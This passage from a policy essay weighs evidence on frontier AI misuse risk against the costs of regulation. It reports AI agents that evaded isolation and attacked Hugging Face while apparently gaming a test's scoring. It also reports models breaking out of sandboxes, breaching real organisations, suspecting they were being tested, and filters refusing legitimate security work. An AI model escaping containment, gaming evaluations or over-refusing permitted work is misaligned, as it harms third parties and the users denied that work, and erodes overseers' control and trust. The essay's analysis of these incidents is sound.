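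The exercise can't support that conclusion. Comparing two models can show which helps more, but both might help a great deal. Failing to find a difference in a very small group also isn't evidence that there is none.

Using Kimi K3 as the baseline raises a wider problem with marginal risk. If a new open-weight model can do only what an older one already does, releasing it adds little danger, and it would be odd to blame its developer. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. A regulator would also need a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI.

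### What Anthropic's thresholds mean

Anthropic sounds more worried than the trial would suggest. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's tests of the model, explains the two levels of chemical and biological ability by which Anthropic sorts its models. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

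A CB-1 rating and the trial's result can both be right. Mythos 5.1 came out more than a year after the trial ended, and a person with a basic technical background may know more than most of the trial's novices did. The standard of proof also differs, because a careful company may treat a model as dangerous long before anyone has measured how much it helps such people. Hindustan Times reports that the main developers tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would provide such help.

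Judging whether a model reaches CB-2 has become harder. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

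Anthropic had experts use Mythos 5.2, released in November, on two demanding research scenarios. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often mistook minor variations on existing work for new ideas.

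So the model seems to save experts a lot of time but does not yet give them a workable plan. Even the time saved is uncertain, because the figures are estimates rather than comparisons with experts who worked unaided, and people are poor judges of what they could have done without the model.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these system cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed its mind. Without such a figure, a company can always find that the latest model is only a little better than the last. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic relies heavily on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 it could find was from May. Human trials are probably the better guide, but they are slow, and Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between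 June and November.

Filters limit the general public's access to these abilities. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to everyone as Fable 5.2, with filters that block most biology research tasks, and offers Mythos itself to organisations it has vetted. An open-weight release would make such filters ineffective because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and the developer can't take it back. If an open-weight model reached CB-1, the only remaining protections would be the difficulty of the physical work and any controls on materials.

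### Hacking

A model that can break into a computer in a test can also break into a real one, provided the two are similar enough. Unlike biological misuse, hacking doesn't require lab work such as keeping cells alive, so the evidence on hacking covers more of the steps between a model's ability and actual harm than the evidence on biology does.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has had them attack a simulated computer network. A model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and 6 of 10 in May. With so few runs, a rise of that size would happen by chance nearly one time in five even if nothing had improved. But even one success shows that the ability exists. The simulation can't measure how often a model would succeed against a real company whose staff might notice an intruder and lock it out.

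On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level, and said that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. Anthropic, by contrast, found no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack, and according to Mowshowitz it places Mythos 5.2 below the top level of its own scale. Each company wrote its own definitions, so these labels don't show that Astra is more dangerous than Anthropic's models.

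Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in one of Anthropic's tests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Published flaws are probably easier to find than new ones, especially if the model's training data described them. Better evidence comes from a security firm that Anthropic doesn't name. One in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found for this firm had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried.

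Criminals and spies have used such abilities on real targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers whom it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. In August 2026 hackers tricked the coding agent Cursor into attacking seven companies, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). These cases show that attackers have access to such abilities, because they got commercial products to do what safeguards should have prevented.

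Uplift is harder to establish from real attacks. Hackers were breaking into companies long before they had AI, and no one can rerun the August attacks without Cursor to see how many of the seven would have escaped. A model may let a skilled group attack more targets at once, or it may let an unskilled group carry out attacks it otherwise couldn't, which would be the bigger change because it would add new attackers.

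The same ability also protects people, because attackers cannot use a flaw once it is repaired, with or without AI. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security, said the company had spent the year using successive Claude models to harden the Firefox browser, and that each round had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as its predecessor.

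This argument concerns marginal risk as much as benefits, since a model that helps defenders more than attackers makes everyone safer on balance. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to have the advantage because they have better access to their own systems. They said this assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Mozilla clearly does, but a small hospital running old software may not, and it can't repair a flaw in a product whose maker has gone out of business.

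Safeguards that stop attackers also hinder defenders. Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says it is just as well protected. If so, many of the earlier refusals blocked legitimate work without improving safety. The UK figures and the company tests show what the models can do for an attacker, but they don't measure whether the models help attackers more than defenders, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

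### Attacks that nobody ordered

Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved no such person, so the important question is whether the developer's own controls worked. Kapoor and colleagues excluded this kind of danger from their analysis, describing AI takeover as speculative.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had suffered a break-in between 11 and 13 July. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published reports in August. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

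The attack is among the best-established facts in this field because the victim reported it, the company responsible confirmed it, and outsiders examined it. The break-in at a real company was serious, but it fell far short of the mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage that make a risk catastrophic.

The attack was one of several incidents. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. OpenAI reported the same month that its agents had probed US government websites, and soon afterwards it paused training of its most capable models. By then Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of a misbehaving model causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing these disclosures as the reason.

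AP writes that models have "gone rogue", which suggests something more sinister than METR's explanation. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents attacked a company because it might help them pass a test. They had already been assigned to hack, so the incident is weak evidence of how the same model would behave on an ordinary task, such as planning a holiday. But METR's explanation is also worrying. If a model can attack a third party without malice, training it to be friendly may not be enough, and its developer has to rely on effective containment.

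Anthropic tested whether its models would break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine a program. It weakened the sandbox, put the models in more than 1,800 situations inside it, and made most of the tasks impossible to solve without getting out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the situations, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

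This is a large improvement if the models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. A model that recognises a test might stay inside the sandbox for that reason alone, and Anthropic admits that this makes real behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of how staff use the model and research into the model's inner workings. Those methods help, but most require access that only the company can grant.

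### Developers as their own examiners

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell the models, which have incentives both to understate and to overstate the danger. A finding of danger can delay a product or bring in a regulator, but it also makes the product look powerful to potential customers.

The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. However, outside testers can test only what the company gives them. METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That made the test stricter, but a less scrupulous company could hand over a weaker version.

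A dispute about how much AI speeds up research shows how much these assessments still depend on judgement. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its own research and development, and the company concluded that its use of Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Mowshowitz objects that only days earlier METR had estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's conclusion. But the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its share offering to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

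None of this suggests that Anthropic invented its results, and its critics rely on figures it published itself. A developer that tests less or keeps its results private gives critics less to criticise, so it may look safer than Anthropic while being more dangerous. Comparisons between companies are therefore unreliable as long as each decides what to measure and publish.

### Demonstrated, inferred and conjectural risks

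The dangers differ in how much of the path to harm anyone has observed.

| Danger | Ability | Access | Uplift | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known biological weapon | Strong on written tests | Shown for information, untested for the whole task | Probably modest with 2025 models, unknown with newer ones | None known |
| Experts develop a new biological weapon | Partial, in Anthropic's judgement | Limited by filters and vetting | Experts report saving time | None known |
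| Criminals or spies hack with a model's help | Shown | Shown | Likely, but not measured | Real break-ins |
| A model attacks a target without orders | Shown | No malicious user needed | Does not apply | Real break-ins |
| AI permanently escapes human control | Not shown | No malicious user needed | Does not apply | None |

There are demonstrated cases of people using AI models to break into computer systems, and of models doing so on their own. Models could also enable a cyberattack that costs billions of dollars, but this is an inference from those cases. Such an attack would take the same abilities, a more important target and worse luck, but no new discovery. Defenders could still prevent it by repairing their software quickly enough.

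Concluding that a model could help someone cause a biological catastrophe takes more steps of inference. The models know enough to help, and they probably give beginners some help in practice, but nobody has observed a beginner make a weapon with that help. Repeating the 2025 trial with current models and enough participants would make the inference much stronger or weaker. Until then, anyone who cites exam scores as proof of danger, or the four-against-five result as proof of safety, is claiming more than they know.

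Permanent loss of control remains conjecture. AP quotes Amodei's estimate from last year of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", but no experiment produced that number. The fear is greatest in biology, where Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a weapons project by itself. The Hugging Face attack makes permanent loss of control more plausible because it shows that many agents can act together against their developer's intentions, though not that they could keep doing so after the developer noticed.

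## What regulation could cost in innovation and in the lead over rivals

People who warn that regulation would harm innovation may mean any of four kinds of harm. These affect different people, and a rule that causes little harm of one kind can cause a lot of another.

| Cost | What is lost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance spending | Money for staff, audits and legal advice | The developer's owners, and its customers if it raises prices |
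| Delayed benefits | Months of using a better model | Everyone who would have used it or gained from its use |
| Deterred entry | Companies and products that never appear | Would-be founders, and customers who would have had more choice |
| A lost lead | Time ahead of foreign rivals | The whole country, including people who never use AI |

An annual audit that a rich developer could easily afford might keep a start-up out of the market. A three-month wait before release involves little paperwork, but people who need the model must do without it for those months.

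The hardest of these costs to measure is the loss of companies that regulation deters from entering the market. In a paper on state AI laws, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the long-run cost of regulation includes the projects and products that never materialise. Those losses are real, but economists can't survey companies that were never founded, so they have to infer the losses from what happened when other industries came under new rules.

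### The compliance bill

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, specifically regulates developers of frontier models. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing their models' risks.

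Official cost figures for AI bills mostly cover the government's own spending. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists an "unknown but potentially significant" cost of enforcing the bill's whistleblower protections. Another California bill, AB 1018, deals with automated decisions about individuals, not frontier models, and the state estimates that it would cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. AEI, a free-market think tank, quotes that estimate and calls the price "staggering".

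A rough calculation gives the order of magnitude of what a developer would pay to comply. Suppose a law obliges a developer to employ 50 more people at $500,000 each, or $25 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold and 0.25% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The $1 billion rule in the earlier break-even calculation would cost as much as forty such teams. A law that mainly requires documents and reports is therefore likely to cost much less than $1 billion a year, unless it also delays products.

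The actual cost of compliance depends on how much of the required work developers already do. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results would spend little extra under SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also call for written safety policies, so a company can reuse some of its work across all three. But a law also does less to reduce risk if developers already do most of what it requires.

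SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all its duties. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped them at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model whose computing cost $500 million, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. A fine transfers money to the state rather than wasting it, but a developer that can't tell in advance what counts as a violation may abandon a useful project to avoid being fined.

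### Benefits that arrive late

Delay can easily cost more than compliance. In an article on AI regulation, the Cato Institute cites forecasts that AI will add 1 to 2% to American GDP over the next decade, and more optimistic ones of 8% or 15%. Suppose the gain builds up evenly and a rule delays all of it by three months. In an economy of $30 trillion, annual output would be about $7.5 billion lower if the eventual gain is 1%, and about $60 billion lower if it is 8%. The smaller amount would pay for 300 compliance teams of the size imagined above. A real rule would delay less of the gain, since people could keep using existing models.

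Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people learn during it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, imagines a regulator who doesn't know whether a technology is harmful and can find out only by letting people use it. If harm appears in the first period of use, the regulator can withdraw the technology before the second.

As an illustration, suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4. The regulator gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. If use taught the regulator nothing, it would be right to allow the technology only when the probability of harm was below 25%. Because use does reveal the harm, the limit rises to about 39%. (The formula in Gans's 2024 draft would give 61%, but it has a minus sign where his own derivation requires a plus.)

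If nobody can withdraw the technology once people have adopted it, however, immediate full adoption is right only when the probability of harm is below about 15%. If the probability is a little higher, it is best to let some people use the technology and watch what happens.

The same delay is therefore easier to justify before an open-weight release, which a developer can't undo, than before the release of a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Learning by doing also works poorly for catastrophic risks, because the first sign of harm might be the catastrophe.

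Gans is replying to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who recommend delay because they assume that regulators learn about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. For frontier models, their assumption and Gans's are both partly true. As the Hugging Face attack showed, testing can reveal some dangers before any customer is exposed to them, but other problems appear only when millions of users try things that testers never thought of. A waiting period therefore has to include testing, because if nobody examines the model during those three months, society loses the benefits and learns nothing.

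### Small firms and app developers

The most careful evidence on how rules affect innovation comes from a French labour law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, compared firms on either side of this threshold. Unusually many firms stayed just below 50 employees, and the share of firms that innovated fell sharply at that size.

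That pattern alone could have other causes, so the economists also looked at what happened when demand grew in a firm's export markets. Growing demand normally leads firms to innovate more, but firms just below the limit responded much less. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They estimate the welfare loss at 2.2% of consumption or more. The rules reduced only patents for minor improvements. A firm that is going to cross the limit anyway has a reason to attempt something big enough to take it well past 50 employees.

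SB 53 could create a similar trap for a developer with revenue of $490 million, but few companies are likely to be in that position. The research organisation Epoch AI projected that only about ten models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> calculations by 2026, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

For companies far above the limits, a rule's effect on innovation depends on whether its burden grows with the company. The French burden does, at least in part, because the works council's budget is a share of payroll. That is why the model of Aghion and colleagues predicts that large firms innovate less too. A safety framework costs roughly the same to write whether the developer earns $1 billion or $50 billion, so it should do little to discourage a large company from growing. Mandatory testing of every new AI model would be more like the French case, because a company that produced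 more models would pay more.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, seems to have done much more damage. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%. The researchers estimate that this reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by 32% in the long run.

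Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) object that Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps at the same time. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had to comply with the same law, saw no comparable collapse and kept shrinking at about the same pace as before. Janßen and colleagues had no group of apps that the law left untouched, so they could not separate its effect from the effect of Google's cleanup.

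The critics are probably right about most of the apps that disappeared. They have less evidence for their suggestion that Google's stricter reviews and new search methods explain the apps that never appeared. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, of whom one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law evidently deterred some developers, though the headline numbers greatly overstate its effect.

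An app may be one person's spare-time project, and a few days of legal work can make it not worth launching. A frontier model costs so much that the same legal work would hardly affect the decision to build one. But Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that nobody could tell in advance which ones would succeed. The same applies to new frontier developers, and there are only a handful of possible ones, so deterring even one could mean losing the company that would have found a cheaper or safer way to build models.

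### When a supplier walks away

A rule for developers could harm companies that it doesn't cover. DuPont and other large chemical companies used to supply the plastics and silicone that medical implant makers needed. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Hundreds of injured patients could no longer get money from Vitek, so many of them sued DuPont. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed, and suppliers began to stop selling to makers of every kind of implant.

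Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Foreign implant makers, who had easier access to foreign suppliers, were less affected. The suppliers' innovation didn't measurably decline, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

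Of these cases, this one applies best to a few companies with revenues in the billions. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells one general-purpose input to many industries, most of which contribute little to its revenue. If it were legally liable for everything customers did with its model, the developer might stop serving hospitals or biology laboratories, where one lawsuit could cost more than years of subscriptions bring in. The lost sales would barely affect the developer, but a small company that had built a promising diagnostic tool on its model would lose access to that model. The Senate draft that would make companies responsible for mitigating their models' harms could have this effect if its terms were vague, but a duty to publish a safety plan is much less likely to.

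Liability doesn't always reduce innovation. Two earlier studies, one of them by Galasso and Luo, found that greater liability risk went with more research and patenting on average, probably because companies invested in safer designs. In a later brief published by Cato, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Companies facing mass lawsuits introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected categories while the cases lasted, typically about seven years. Their patenting didn't slow, and they began introducing more new products again once the cases ended. Devices introduced afterwards had fewer and less severe reported problems.

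Seven years is a long time in AI, so even a temporary slowdown could matter. The safer devices also make it harder to count every product that companies withheld as a loss, since some may have been better kept off the market.

### The lesson of nuclear power

Many people believe that safety rules made nuclear power, a useful technology, unaffordable. The Institute for Progress blames regulation for much of the rise in American nuclear construction costs, as does the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*.

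*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 American plants and found that the cost of a new plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For one common design, 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision on site. The Institute for Progress uses that figure to support its case. But bad management can raise indirect costs as well as regulation can, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase was due to regulation.

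Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes of rising costs for one part of a nuclear plant, the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attributed about 30% of the rise between 1976 and 2017 to interference by inspectors and other safety staff. Roughly another 30% came from design changes, many of which had several purposes, including safety. Most of the rest came from productivity falling for other reasons, such as workers waiting for tools and materials. Safety therefore accounted for at least about 30% of the rise, but this estimate covers only a structure that made up 3 to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

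New requirements imposed during construction were especially harmful. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) quotes a figure of around $60 million a year for the ordinary costs of regulation, including fees and liabilities, at an average American nuclear plant. That is small compared with the overrun at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose expansion had exceeded its first estimate by $11 billion by 2020, although Vogtle had many problems besides regulation.

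Developers train models in months and can change software without rebuilding physical structures, so shifting rules would hurt them less than they hurt reactor builders. Even so, a regulator that changed its tests after a model was trained could force the developer to repeat very expensive work. Officials can avoid much of this by finalizing the requirements for a model before its training starts.

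Makarin and colleagues also report that after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, construction of new reactors slowed abruptly, mainly in democracies, and utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement. Those older plants were more likely to have accidents. The economists estimate that the additional air pollution from fossil fuels shortened lives by a total of 318 million years worldwide. They warn against taking the number literally, and they could not put a value on any meltdowns avoided because fewer reactors existed.

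Something similar could happen with AI models. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 broke out far less often than Mythos 5. A rule that delayed the newer model without restricting the older one would have left customers with the version that broke out more often. But newer models are also usually more capable, so a developer can't assume its latest model is safer overall just because it behaves better.

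### Rules that suit the companies they bind

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because it hurts their smaller competitors more. A company with billions in revenue can pay for a compliance department, while a start-up may have to choose between hiring a lawyer and hiring an engineer. The Cato Institute argues that established companies therefore support rules whose cost they can absorb, and that rules based on model size or computing power favour them over newcomers. On this view, Amodei and Altman's support for regulation is a reason for suspicion.

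Coverage thresholds are the usual reply to the concern that regulation burdens new companies. SB 53's main duties begin only at $500 million in revenue, so a new company can build and sell a frontier model for some time before it has to meet them, and until then it has a small cost advantage over OpenAI. Cato's objection to thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training is odd, because a newcomer with a more efficient training method would need less computing and might escape the rule altogether.

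The exemption is incomplete. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report includes details such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the developer, and writing it costs little compared with training a frontier model.

A more serious worry is that established developers could shape the rules after a law passes. SB 53 instructs the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, which gives companies a regular opportunity to argue for changes. Established developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so officials will depend on them for advice. These companies might persuade a regulator to require a testing method that they already use and that a newcomer would have to license or rebuild. A revenue threshold can't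 prevent this, because the newcomer would have to adopt the method once it grew past the threshold. Publishing the regulator's reasons and funding its own technical staff would help more.

Established developers may also use their influence to keep rules weak. Anthropic's lobbyists promoted an industry draft under which the government could rarely block a model. The draft would do little to keep competitors out and would mainly protect the companies that already have dangerous models. This is also regulatory capture, but it calls for stronger regulation instead of none.

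Pressure for strict rules can also come from outside the industry. Makarin and colleagues found that donations from fossil-fuel companies were correlated with votes against nuclear power in Congress only after Chernobyl. A technology's competitors may gain from rules that are too strict. Anyone judging a proposed AI law by its supporters needs to ask what each would gain from its specific clauses, since the same company may want one clause to shut out a rival and another to protect itself.

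### The argument about China

Cato also argues that AI will advance "regardless of regulations enacted by the United States", so that the most likely result of American rules is an advantage for China. In full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A domestic rule slows domestic developers.
2. Foreign rivals do not slow down.
3. The lost lead does more harm than the rule prevents.
4. Nothing else protects the lead.

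Whether a rule slows developers depends on what it requires. Reporting an incident takes staff time but doesn't delay the next model. A required wait before public release postpones sales and loses the country some income, but it doesn't reduce what the country's laboratories know. During the wait, the developer can continue its research and the government can use the model.

Waits can also add up. If a developer must wait three months before selling each model but can work on the next one meanwhile, every release comes three months late, but its lead shrinks by three months only once. If the developer has to stop work on the next model during the wait, the delay grows with every generation. A developer that would otherwise produce two generations a year would fall up to six months behind in the first year and further behind in the next.

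If the American lead over China is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a single three-month wait would use up a quarter to half of it, and repeated waits that stopped all work could use up all of it within two years. His estimate is one executive's judgement, and he gives it as an upper range, so the usual lead may be smaller. The size of the lead also depends on what one compares. A Chinese model might match an American one on written tests while China still had far fewer chips to run it on.

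If regulation slows American developers, Chinese developers might slow down too, to the extent that they learn by imitating American models. The United States can require any company that sells models there to follow its rules, just as the GDPR applies to firms outside Europe that handle Europeans' data. Those rules would not restrict what Chinese developers build for use at home or for their own government. An agreement between the two governments could restrict that, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Until they can check, a long American pause probably would not lead to a Chinese one.

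The premise about harm is the hardest to establish. A shorter lead might let an authoritarian state gain a military advantage or let a less careful developer reach dangerous capabilities first. Those dangers are serious, but the argument works only if they outweigh the harm that the rule would have prevented, and Cato's article doesn't compare the two. An American lead also doesn't protect against an American model that attacks a hospital's computers or helps a terrorist in Ohio. It can even be a reason for caution, since a country that is a year ahead risks less by taking two months for testing than one that is level with its rival.

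Some safety rules would protect the lead. If Chinese spies stole the trained parameters of the best American model, the United States would immediately lose its lead in models, however fast American companies had been working. SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections in place before they began training. A rule like that costs money and might slow developers down, but the country that adopts it may end up further ahead.

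Export controls on advanced chips also protect the lead by slowing the rival, but the United States used them inconsistently in 2026. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

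Chinese developers could also rent computing power on restricted chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to deal with this loophole. A week later it put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, on its trade blacklist. Leaders of both parties in the House have since supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese users remote access to them.

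It is hard to approve the sale of 880,000 chips to China and also argue that a few weeks of safety testing would put the American lead at too much risk. Defenders of the sales could reply that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but they would then be accepting that something besides the lead in models matters. Some chips reach China despite export controls, and Nvidia bears much of the cost of the controls in lost sales. Still, Congress can choose how strictly to enforce them. If a safety rule delays American developers by two months and tighter chip controls delay Chinese developers by at least as much, the United States keeps its lead with the safety rule in place.

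## Acting before the evidence is conclusive

For the gravest risks from frontier models, the first conclusive evidence may be a disaster. Legislators who don't want to wait for one have to act on incomplete evidence, and some of the rules they pass will turn out to have been unnecessary. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice on governing these models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a phrase borrowed from an international scientific report. Early measures may prove useless, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities improve suddenly.

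A rough probability is often enough to compare a rule's expected benefits with its drawbacks. When people can't agree on even a rough one, or when a mistake would be permanent, they often turn to other principles. Precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something that might be dangerous. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Keeping options open means preferring reversible steps until people know more.

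### Precaution and worst cases

The strictest form of precaution forbids anything that might endanger the public unless the person who wants to do it can prove it safe (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026). No developer could prove a frontier model safe, so strict precaution would stop development for the foreseeable future.

A strict precautionary principle would also stop regulation, an objection the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made well known in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A safety rule can endanger people, for example by delaying a medicine or letting a less careful developer take the lead, and no regulator can prove that it won't. The principle therefore forbids both releasing a model and blocking it. Sunstein argues that people find it helpful only because they look at some risks and overlook others. For example, the caution about nuclear power that followed Chernobyl left people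 breathing more pollution from fossil fuels.

The European Union uses a milder version of the precautionary principle, weighing the downsides of regulating against the downsides of not regulating. That avoids the contradiction, but it is close to an ordinary cost-benefit test, with the added point that a lack of proof doesn't justify doing nothing. Precaution still differs from that test in who has to produce the evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Placing the burden of proof on the developer was sensible there, because Anthropic could test the model and the safeguards' downsides were small compared with the possible harm. Placing the same burden on a developer would be much harder to defend if the precaution were a ten-year ban.

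Maximin avoids the argument over proof by ignoring probabilities. Sunstein thinks this usually makes it a terrible guide to regulation, since it can sacrifice large and likely benefits to prevent something that will almost certainly never happen. He finds it more attractive when the worst outcome is catastrophic, nobody can put a probability on it, and preventing it doesn't require giving up very large gains. A duty to protect a model's parameters from theft might meet these conditions, but a ban on frontier development doesn't, because it could forgo enormous gains.

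It is also unclear which option has the worse worst case. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would probably continue their research if democracies stopped. No American law can reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe to zero. If human extinction is possible with or without a law, both options have the same worst outcome, and choosing between them requires comparing probabilities, which maximin ignores.

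### Irreversible releases and irreversible laws

Delaying a release keeps options open, which can be worth the cost. Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion in benefits but has a 10% chance of causing $60 billion of damage. Releasing it immediately has an expected gain of $4 billion. Suppose also that six months of testing would show conclusively whether the model is harmful, and that the delay would cost $1 billion. A developer that tested first would have a 90% chance of finding the model safe and releasing it, for an expected gain of $8 billion after the cost of the delay. Testing first is therefore better, even though an immediate release would pass a cost-benefit test.

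That calculation assumes nobody can undo the release. If the developer could withdraw a harmful model after $5 billion of damage, immediate release would have an expected gain of $8.5 billion, and the six months of testing would be a mistake.

An open-weight release is the irreversible case, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide while it worked out how to comply, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break*. (Switching a model off doesn't undo the harm it has already done, so even these releases are only partly reversible.)

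Laws can be hard to undo as well. Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. Winter and Bullock use this example to argue that governments are bad at predicting technology and that their early choices tend to last. Repealing a law takes as much political effort as passing one, and Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Repeal also can't make up for companies that the law deterred people from founding.

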